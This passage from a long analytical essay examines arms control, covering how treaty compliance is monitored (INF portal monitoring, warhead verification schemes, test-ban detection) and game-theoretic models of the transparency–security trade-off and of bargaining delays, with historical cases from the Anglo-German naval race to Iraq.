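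A later Russian case was nearly the reverse. START banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. According to Podvig and Woolf, this allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed, so one could call it a militarily significant violation. The United States chose not to object, and the two sides agreed that a red box on the missile's container would distinguish the new type from the old. Military significance may guide the design of monitoring, but these two cases suggest that it poorly predicts how governments will respond to a violation.

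Even inspectors can miss weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases and factories. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The United States learned that East Germany had them from the announcement, not from inspections. Three Soviet allies turned out to hold 72 missiles in total, a small number compared with the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty.

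The INF Treaty collapsed over a violation that the United States believed it had detected. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. It showed its evidence to some allies but never to Russia or the public. The charge rested on secret intelligence about whether missiles fired from two different launchers were the same, which outsiders could not check as they could the position of a radar. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. By the time of the dispute, neither government was very attached to the treaty, and it ended in August 2019.

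### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of germ weapons. It has no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government expanded its programme under a civilian cover organisation, Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people on it.

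In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. O'Neill lists the outbreak among the cases in which the Reagan administration and its American critics still disagreed about the facts in 1987. Proof came later, mostly from human sources. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the Soviet account plausible, led a team that mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

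The programme had by then run for more than 15 years. Under Fearon's formula, with the standard payoffs and a discount rate of 0.1, restraint can hold only if violations are detected within about seven years. Satellite images could show Biopreparat's buildings but not what was growing in them, and vaccine and weapons factories can use much of the same equipment. Inspections might not have solved the problem. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after Pasechnik had told them what to look for. They saw much that alarmed them, but their hosts still denied everything.

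The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, so Soviet cheating left it less exposed than a hidden Soviet nuclear monopoly would have. This may be why it accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a way to verify compliance. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

### What monitoring can see in 2025–26

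Governments can now detect nuclear tests far better than the scientists at Geneva could. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, has never entered into force, but its organisation runs a worldwide network that detects tremors and sound waves and samples the air for radioactive material. The network picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reports that the network reached full underwater coverage for the first time in 2026. The last American station, in Antarctica, was certified that October, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026).

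Very small nuclear tests remain hard to detect. A state can also muffle a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a method called decoupling. This can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, so that a one-kiloton explosion resembles one of 14 tonnes. The state would have to dig the cavity without attracting attention and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to spot, at a time when China faces allegations of conducting them in secret. A country that already has many tested designs might use a tiny explosion to refine or check a weapon. This would be unlikely to change the military balance, but a dispute about it could still do political damage.

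Inspectors could look for a cavity or traces of gas, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's interview with the head of the test-ban organisation, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

Satellites can count silos, bombers and submarines in port, but they can't count the warheads inside a missile or a storage bunker. Under START, inspectors could check at short notice that a deployed missile carried no more warheads than its owner had declared. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define them, and Woolf notes that neither side could confirm the other's figure. New START brought back inspections of deployed missiles, but these stopped in 2020 and the treaty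 expired in February 2026. No treaty has limited the warheads the United States and Russia keep in storage. A state with room on its missiles could load many of those warheads within months, and its rival's inspectors would have to go inside the bunkers to count them beforehand.

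## Why inspections can threaten the state inspected

An inspector who counts the warheads in a bunker also learns its layout and its guards' routine, which would help anyone planning to attack it. A state has to show enough to prove that it is complying, but what it shows may also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and regard it as the main obstacle to arms control.

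### Coe and Vaynman's model

Two states, A and B, divide something of value each period, such as influence over a region. B can try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and an armed B can demand a larger share from then on. A can respond with sanctions, a buildup of its own or war, which the model groups together as "conflict" because all three are costly.

B also chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors. If it stays closed, A relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. If it opens, A is more likely to notice an attempt to arm, but A also does better in any conflict because it knows more about B's forces. A may miss an attempt to arm, but it never gets a false alarm, as can happen in O'Neill's examples.

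Without a deal, B arms and stays closed to inspection. It gains nothing by hiding that it is arming, since A expects it to, but secrecy protects its prospects in a conflict. A either tolerates B's arming or starts a conflict to stop it. Both could do better if B restrained its arming and A gave it a larger share in return.

B will keep to such a deal if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain:

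δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the probability that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the total value the deal saves, and G is how much better off B would be armed than caught. S is the largest reward A can offer B for complying. B loses that reward if A catches the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known.

Suppose the two states divide a benefit worth 1 per period, or 10 in total at δ = 0.9. If they fought now, A would get 6 and B would get 2, so conflict would destroy 2. An armed B would get 8. Each attempt to arm costs 0.2 and has a one in five chance of success. Without a deal, A would start a conflict, because waiting for B to arm would leave A with less than 5. With S = 2 and G = 6, the condition holds if τ is at least 36 per cent.

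If A can reach that level by its own means, the two states can make a closed deal, which needs no help from B. Otherwise they need an open deal, and then there is also a maximum to what the inspectors can learn. B could always expel them and start arming, which is worth about 3 to it in this example, so the deal must give B at least that much and can leave at most about 7 for A. If the inspectors' knowledge raises A's value from a conflict above 7, A would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal, and B will refuse to let the inspectors in.

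Suppose A can detect one attempt in ten unaided, and each further 10 percentage points of detection shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A:

| Shift per 10 points of detection | Minimum detection to deter B | Maximum that is safe for B | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.1 | 40% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 45% | 61% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 52% | 44% | No |

The minimum rises because a stronger A insists on a larger share, which leaves less for B and makes cheating more attractive. In the last row, A needs at least a 52 per cent chance of detection, but B can't safely allow more than 44 per cent, so no deal is possible even though both would gain from one.

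The top row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result. If openness doesn't affect the two sides' prospects in a conflict, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, even with imperfect monitoring. B can be as open as A wants without risk. If B cheated under near-perfect monitoring, A would know at once and could respond at least as well as it could have without a deal.

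This result assumes that B is unlikely to finish arming before A can react. In the example, if each attempt had more than a 37 per cent chance of success, even perfect monitoring would not deter B. Fast breakout is therefore a separate problem from the trade-off, and inspections that were harmless to B would not solve it.

Coe and Vaynman also model the case where both states can arm and inspect. A severe trade-off for either state is then enough to prevent an open deal between them.

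The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look for and what else is nearby. Plutonium and enriched uranium come from a small number of large plants, which work slowly and are hard to disguise. Turning these materials into bombs is quicker, takes less space and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. A ban on making the materials is therefore easier to inspect safely than a ban on making them into weapons. Inspections are also less risky for a country with a free press and privately owned factories, because its rivals already know much about it.

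### Armies and air forces between the wars

The great powers limited their battleships after the First World War because spies could count them in the shipyards, but they never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily a government could cheat. A country with conscription could call up many trained men from outside its standing army. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and American negotiators ruled out limits on military aircraft because they couldn't distinguish military production from civilian production.

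Under the Treaty of Versailles the Allies had supervised German disarmament on site, and both the British and the French thought this had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain opposed them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that inspectors might discover its stocks of war material, some of which had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain could accept such low stocks only as long as other countries did not know about them. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States similarly worried about letting Japan learn how well American forces could defend the Philippines.

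The British were worried about France as well as Germany. Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked it, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little that promise was worth. This differs somewhat from the model, where the danger is that the inspecting state will use what it learns in a conflict. But if France had lost faith in its ally, it might also have been less willing to disarm.

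Another possible explanation, in line with Jervis's theory, is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in the records. States did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive. A simpler explanation, that France and Germany wanted different things, is harder to rule out. France wanted to stay stronger than Germany, while Germany demanded equal rights and walked out of the disarmament conference in Geneva in October 1933. Even if inspections had been harmless, the two countries would have had to agree on the limits.

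### Saddam Hussein's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did so because he feared for his life. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Most of the obstructed visits were to Saddam's palaces or to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence that he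 still had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman seem to overstate their case when they conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered several palaces and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States still invaded four months later. Saddam also planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so Washington would have had reason to demand inspections indefinitely.

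### Telling military technology from civilian

Most military technology has a civilian counterpart, which complicates arms control more for some weapons than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, distinguish two properties. One is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the versions are hard to tell apart, a state has to allow closer inspection to prove that it is complying.

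The other property, which they call integration, is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. An inspector examining a widely used technology is more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the agreement. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs more openness when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a state can safely allow less openness when the technology is widely used.

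Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for a deal (2 cases). | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Deals are possible if states restrict inspections or do without them (16 cases). |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials, chemical weapons. Deals often need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate (6 cases). | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons since 1970. A "dead zone" for deals (5 cases). |

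Nuclear technology is an example of the bottom left cell. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only an inspector can check which it is doing. But the inspector learns little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, during talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because this gave Moscow less reason to attack.

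Space technology moved into the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators kept asking for it to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of satellites and spacecraft could disclose too much. The administration's statement is weak evidence for the theory, because many of its officials opposed any ban on anti-satellite weapons.

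The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because nobody can properly verify compliance. That is reasonable, but it suggests the theory better predicts whether an agreement will have inspections than whether governments will sign one. Vaynman and Volpe also expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more hopeful about monitoring the large computing clusters that train AI systems, but warns that monitoring could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

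The two theories differ over why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in the 1970s but not in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles, which by then stood in underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets on a launch pad. Both changes probably mattered, because a distinctive silo helps with verification only if the other side can photograph it.

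### From "anytime, anywhere" to the factory gate

Mobile missiles were harder to monitor than silos, because their launchers could move at night and hide from satellites. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering talks to limit both sides. Richter counts 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in the American deployment in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The Pershings could hit Soviet targets very soon after launch, so each side had reason to fear a surprise attack.

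In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site that might be involved in making or storing the missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the inspections as a way to spy on its other weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that American officials, confident that Moscow would refuse, sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves.

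By the second round, which began in 1985, Soviet leaders had started to change their minds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on conventional forces, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, argued that the inspections the Americans wanted were "harmless enough".

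According to the National Security Archive (2019), the Americans proposed "any time and place" inspections in March 1987 and were surprised when the Soviets accepted. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz even deeper inspections than Washington was ready for. American officials now had to seriously consider that Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth aircraft and advanced radar. The CIA recommended abandoning on-site inspections. Officials nicknamed the American proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. Coe and Vaynman date the American move towards narrower inspections to 1986, but in September 1987 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported that two-hour-notice inspections of any suspected factory were still under consideration. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser,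 said the intelligence agencies were divided over the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American plants.

The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December was much narrower. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, but only at sites named in the treaty. Each side could also post up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

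The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles were much alike, and they left the plant in similar canisters and railway wagons, but the second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of the SS-25 was 3.07 metres. According to the official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans could not enter the plant, but they could weigh and measure the wagons that left it and check the missile inside with an X-ray scanner called CargoScan. The scanner measured the length and diameter of the second stage without showing the rest of the missile's design.

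The Americans could also open eight canisters a year, chosen at random. If 80 missiles left the plant in a year and five were disguised SS-20s, opening eight canisters would give a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one, even without the scanner. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

The arrangement had one serious test, in early 1990, when Soviet officials objected to how CargoScan worked, including how it stored images. On 1 March they refused to let a wagon be scanned. The Americans kept the wagon under watch in their compound until 9 March, when the Soviets removed it and sent out two more without scans. The Federation of American Scientists records that the inspectors had the first canister opened, which the treaty allowed, and that Secretary of State James Baker protested. Experts from both sides then spent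 five days at Votkinsk agreeing on new procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement permitted.

By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The Americans had made 114 inspections at the start to check the Soviet declarations, and the Soviets had made 31. None of this proved that the Soviet Union had no missiles hidden elsewhere. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* had acknowledged this limit when the Senate was considering the treaty. But the treaty banned flight tests, so a hidden force would have become less reliable over the years.

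Coe and Vaynman think both governments came to see the treaty's trade-off as mild. This fits the American side well, because engineers and negotiators had found a way to check the missiles while revealing less. The Soviet side is harder to interpret. Akhromeev's fear was much like the Admiralty's in 1932, but they treat the British fear as a real security risk and the Soviet one as largely the army's embarrassment. Gorbachev also badly wanted an agreement. In February 1987 he had stopped making it conditional on limits on long-range missiles and missile defences, and he hoped it would lead to much deeper cuts. A leader who expects to gain that much may accept risks that a predecessor would have refused, even if the risks have not changed.

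Even if the inspections had not expired, they would probably not have settled the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. They covered only sites on the treaty's lists, and the monitoring at the Votkinsk gate was meant to detect ballistic missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers. The United States stayed away, arguing that a display could not show how far the missile flew. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Both countries suspended it in February 2019, six months before it ended.

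### Showing less to inspectors

A neutral body could carry out the inspections and report only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it. The inspected state may fear that its rival has placed spies among the inspectors, as the United States did in Iraq. The other state may fear that the inspectors will keep quiet about a violation.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely inspected reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for weapons. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that access to the bases might have given the United States targets for a later attack. The United States left the deal in 2018. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that the IAEA had inspected for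 years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency and accused it of helping to justify the attack. The episode gives other governments a reason to hesitate before letting inspectors in, even though the attackers could have located the main plants without them.

Under "managed access", the host lets inspectors into a sensitive site but may cover equipment, switch off computers or limit which rooms they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows a member to demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory, and lets the host protect its secrets in this way. By 2025 no member had demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work between hostile governments.

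Britain and Norway tried out managed access in 2009 by rehearsing the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the country that did, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium. A detector took detailed readings but showed the inspectors only a green or a red light. Hiding the readings protects the weapon's design, but it makes the inspectors depend on the detector. The two countries designed it together because a detector built by the host might show green for a fake, while one built by the inspectors might secretly store the readings.

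In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to inspect a warhead without taking secret readings. An inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. The number that reach each detector would reveal something about the warhead's design, so the host secretly gives each detector a starting count that a genuine warhead will bring to the same total, say, 1,000. A detector that should receive 300 neutrons starts at 700, and one that should receive 450 starts at 550. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees only a row of 1,000s. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through where there should be 300, that detector shows 1,100.

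The host could cheat by choosing starting counts to suit the fake. The host must therefore prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead already known to be genuine. If the host has rigged one set, the inspector has an even chance of using it on the genuine warhead, where the totals will be wrong. After five rounds the chance of exposing the fraud is 97 per cent. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method on blocks of steel and aluminium, and could tell different arrangements apart without recording what the arrangements were.

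Blocks of metal are much simpler than warheads. The method also needs at least one warhead that the inspector is sure is genuine. Inspectors could pick one at random from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. But the test can only confirm that an object is what its owner says it is. To find undeclared warheads, inspectors would have to search places of their own choosing, as "anytime, anywhere" inspections would have allowed.

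## Bargaining over who gives up what

Two governments that could verify compliance with any of a dozen treaties still have to agree on one. Both may prefer any of them to another decade of building weapons, yet each may hold out for a treaty under which it gives up less.

### Holding out for the better deal

Fearon models this as a contest of endurance. A deal gives the first state z a year and the second state 1 − z, where z can only be x or a smaller amount, y. Until one state concedes, the first loses c1 a year and the second loses c2. Whichever state concedes first accepts the deal that is worse for it, and both then keep to that deal permanently.

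Let x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and both costs be 0.5. If the first state waits another year, it forgoes the 0.4 it could have had by conceding and pays 0.5 as well, a loss of 0.9. If the second state concedes, the first gains an extra 0.2 a year for ever, worth 2 today at a discount rate of r = 0.1. Waiting and conceding are therefore equally good if the second state concedes at a rate of 0.45 a year. The second state is in the same position. In equilibrium each concedes at that rate, so the combined rate is 0.9 a year and the average wait is 1/0.9, or about 1.1 years. In general, unless one side concedes at the outset, the expected delay is

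(x − y)/(r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

At r = 0.02, an extra 0.2 a year is worth 10 today rather than 2, so both sides hold out longer. The average delay rises to 5.6 years, and the chance of a deal within the first year falls from 59 to 16 per cent. Patience makes a treaty easier to enforce, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it also prolongs bargaining over its terms. Earlier theorists had expected patient rivals with good monitoring to have little trouble cooperating.

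The waiting is also wasteful. Each state expects to do no better than if it had accepted the worse deal, worth 0.4 a year, on the first day. An even split would have given each 0.5 a year. Fearon admits that allowing only two deals is probably his most restrictive assumption. If both sides know everything about each other and can propose any split, standard theory predicts immediate agreement.

But governments don't know how well their rivals can cope without a deal, and each has reason to exaggerate its own stamina. In a second version of the model, each state knows only its own yearly cost, which is between 1 and 2, and the winner takes the whole benefit. At r = 0.1, a state with a cost of 1.1 will hold out for 17 years, one with a cost of 1.5 for four years, and one with a cost of 1.9 for about six months. A long wait is therefore believable evidence of low costs, so a state may refuse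 a fair split to prove that it deserves more.

This version, in which costs are private, also gives a more sensible account of power, since the state with the lower cost gets the better deal. In the first version, doubling the second state's cost to 1 gives that state the better deal 61 per cent of the time, because the equilibrium then requires the first state to concede more readily.

A stand-off should also be shorter when its costs are higher and longer when the two deals are further apart. In the first example, at r = 0.1, raising both costs to 2 cuts the average wait to five months, while changing the deals to 0.8 and 0.2 raises it to 4.3 years. Fearon's rough evidence on patience is that governments agree quickly on short-lived projects, such as propping up a currency, but argue over borders for decades. They may just care more about borders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect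 of patience.

### Battleships and British neutrality

From 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned a German fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, he expected the fleet to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. In 1908 Germany began building four large ships a year. Maurer (2014) counts 29 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) launched by Britain from 1908 to 1912, against 17 by Germany. Germany's naval budget nearly doubled in that time, and Britain's grew by more than 40 per cent.

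Agreeing on terms was harder for Britain and Germany than checking each other's fleets. Battleships are hard to hide, although many people in Britain suspected in 1909 that Germany was secretly speeding up construction. Britain wanted to keep a clear lead while spending less. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor from 1909, was willing to slow the building but wanted Britain to promise neutrality in return.

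In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin and came home with a copy of Germany's next navy bill, which shocked the Admiralty because it was much larger than expected. The two governments then exchanged drafts of a political agreement. Press Association's *German Diplomacy*, a 1915 report of a semi-official German account, gives the first German version, under which each country would observe at least "benevolent neutrality" if the other went to war and try to keep the war from spreading. Britain thought this went too far and offered only a promise to make no unprovoked attack on Germany and pursue no aggressive policy. Bethmann later asked for neutrality only in wars that Germany had not started, but Britain refused this too. On 18 March Bethmann rejected the last British draft as worthless for his purpose, and Germany went ahead with the navy bill.

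On the same day, Winston Churchill, Britain's navy minister, proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would skip building five ships if Germany skipped the three it planned for 1913. Either side could have checked compliance from outside, but the deal would have preserved Britain's lead and offered Germany nothing on neutrality. The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the idea twice in 1913. 1914-1918-online dismisses the later talk of holidays as propaganda, while Maurer thinks Churchill was serious. The offer may have been sincere even though it also helped Churchill with fellow Liberals who disliked naval spending.

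Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, traces the failure to opposing aims: Britain wanted to remove the threat from the German fleet, and Germany wanted a powerful fleet. This was probably a deadlock for Tirpitz, who told a committee of the German parliament in February 1914 that Germany would reject the naval holiday even if Britain formally proposed it. But Bethmann saw the ships as something to trade, and one treasury secretary resigned rather than accept the 1912 increase. Germany therefore looks like a state in deadlock or one holding out for better terms, depending on whose preferences count. Tirpitz had the Kaiser's support and could block a deal.

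The two sides were closer on ships than on neutrality. When the war began, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26. Tirpitz's two-thirds ratio would have given Britain 39 to Germany's 26. A compromise on numbers is easy to imagine, but a partial promise of neutrality would have left Britain arguing during a crisis about who had started the war.

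Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, sees a similar temptation today to trade arms control for political concessions. Some Russian officials want arms talks, but others would rather save them as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Supporters of talks in Washington, Moscow and Beijing also have to worry about seeming too eager, because the other side may then demand more in return. The more Americans stress the value of a crisis hotline, for instance, the more China can show resolve by not answering it.

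### Racing to exhaust a rival

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of a Western plan for smaller armies and a gradual ban on nuclear weapons. The United States did not take up the offer. At the Geneva summit in July, Eisenhower instead proposed "Open Skies", which would let each superpower photograph the other from the air. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, liked the proposal partly because it would relieve public pressure for disarmament while the United States stayed ahead in the arms race.

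Evangelista calls this a deadlock, since most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any treaty they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon thinks they were holding out for a better deal. In a memorandum of June 1955, Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, Dulles knew that the race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first and accept terms better for the United States.

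Dulles's wording supports Fearon, because someone who won't sell cheaply would presumably sell on better terms. But the wording comes from one official's memorandum, and Dulles may have wanted terms that no Soviet government would have accepted, which would amount to deadlock in practice. Evangelista also argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not see the race as costly and could veto concessions. Fearon replies that they had no formal veto, though their testimony to Congress could amount to one. He concedes that if Eisenhower could not have overruled them, their opposition would have prevented a deal even if nobody had been holding out for better terms.

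Hawks see an arms race as a contest that the stronger side can win by building until its rival can't afford to continue. In *Arms races and arms control*, Kydd (2000) models this view. He says game theorists had neglected it in favour of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the spiral of mutual fear.

Fearon's payoffs can show when it is worth racing until a rival gives in. Suppose a state can settle now for 0.4 a year, or race and lose 0.5 a year until its rival gives in, then get 0.6 a year. At a discount rate of r = 0.1, racing is better only if the rival gives in within two years. At r = 0.02, the limit is ten years. If victory is worth 0.9 a year, the limits rise to 4.4 and 22 years. The Soviet Union made large concessions in the INF Treaty, but that was 32 years after Dulles's memorandum, longer than any of these limits. A hawk could reply that Dulles was thinking about the whole Cold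 War, so the stakes were much larger than the arsenals.

Churchill reasoned in much the same way before 1914. He wrote that if Britain kept well ahead, it would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". The strategy partly worked. By spring 1914 even Tirpitz thought that building more ships would only help Churchill keep Britain in front, and 1914-1918-online describes the race as decided almost as soon as it had begun. But the Kaiser still wanted more ships, and Britain never got the agreement it wanted. A government that has lost an arms race can still refuse to admit it, particularly if its leader's prestige depends on the weapons.

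### Relative gains

A state may reject a deal that would make it richer because its rival would gain even more. Suppose a treaty would save A 6 billion dollars a year and B 4 billion. If B refuses because it hopes for 5 billion each, it is bargaining hard, and may sign later if A won't offer more. But B may instead fear that A will spend its extra 2 billion on a weapon that would let it extort far more from B later. This is the relative-gains problem, and holding out would not make the original treaty any safer for B.

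Fearon regards this as a commitment problem. B would sign if A could bind itself not to exploit its new strength. Tit-for-tat may not help, because B may be too weak to retaliate effectively by the time A breaks its word. However, an even split of the savings would leave the balance of power unchanged. Concern about relative gains rules out every deal only if no division would preserve the balance, or if both sides are so unsure who will gain more, and so averse to risk, that they prefer no deal.

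Other scholars had used relative gains to explain failures in trade talks among the United States, Europe and Japan. Fearon finds plenty of hard bargaining in these cases but little evidence that any government feared later threats or extortion. Weapons are more likely to cause such fears. Britain's refusal to promise neutrality is a plausible example. If Germany had defeated France while Britain stood aside, Germany would have had less need for a large army and more money for ships, and it might soon have abandoned a promise to limit its navy.

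### What the Senate will accept

Negotiators must also satisfy people at home. Suppose a deal has a total value of 1 to divide between the two sides. The US Senate will approve it only if the United States gets at least 0.5, and Soviet hardliners will block it if Moscow gets less than 0.45. The American share must then be between 0.5 and 0.55. If the senators demand 0.6, no deal is possible, even though an even split would suit both governments.

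A strict legislature can also help a negotiator. Schelling pointed out that someone who plainly can't concede more may get better terms. Washington used the Senate this way when it warned Moscow that the Senate might reject START because of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, ask why this approval seems easier for hawkish presidents. In their model, a country spends a share m of its resources on arms and its rival spends a share n. A politician's payoff is

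(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n)

The first term is what remains for other purposes. The second is the country's international influence, multiplied by the weight g that the politician gives it. Hawks have a higher g. Suppose both countries spend 20 per cent, and a treaty would cut both to 10:

| | No treaty | Both cut | Rival secretly stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dove (g = 0.5)** | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
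| **Hawk (g = 1.2)** | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.30 |

A dovish president would rather cut arms even if the rival cheats, so senators can't infer from a dove's signature that the rival will comply. A hawkish president signs only when compliance is likely. A senator who shares the hawk's preferences but lacks the president's intelligence reports wants at least an even chance that the rival will comply, and a hawk's signature provides that reassurance.

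A dovish president can make up for this by winning over a senator who knows the subject and is more hawkish than most colleagues. That senator will usually want something in return, such as more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the "ratification premium". The endorsement is still useful evidence that the treaty is safe, even when everyone knows about the concession, because the senator would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty.

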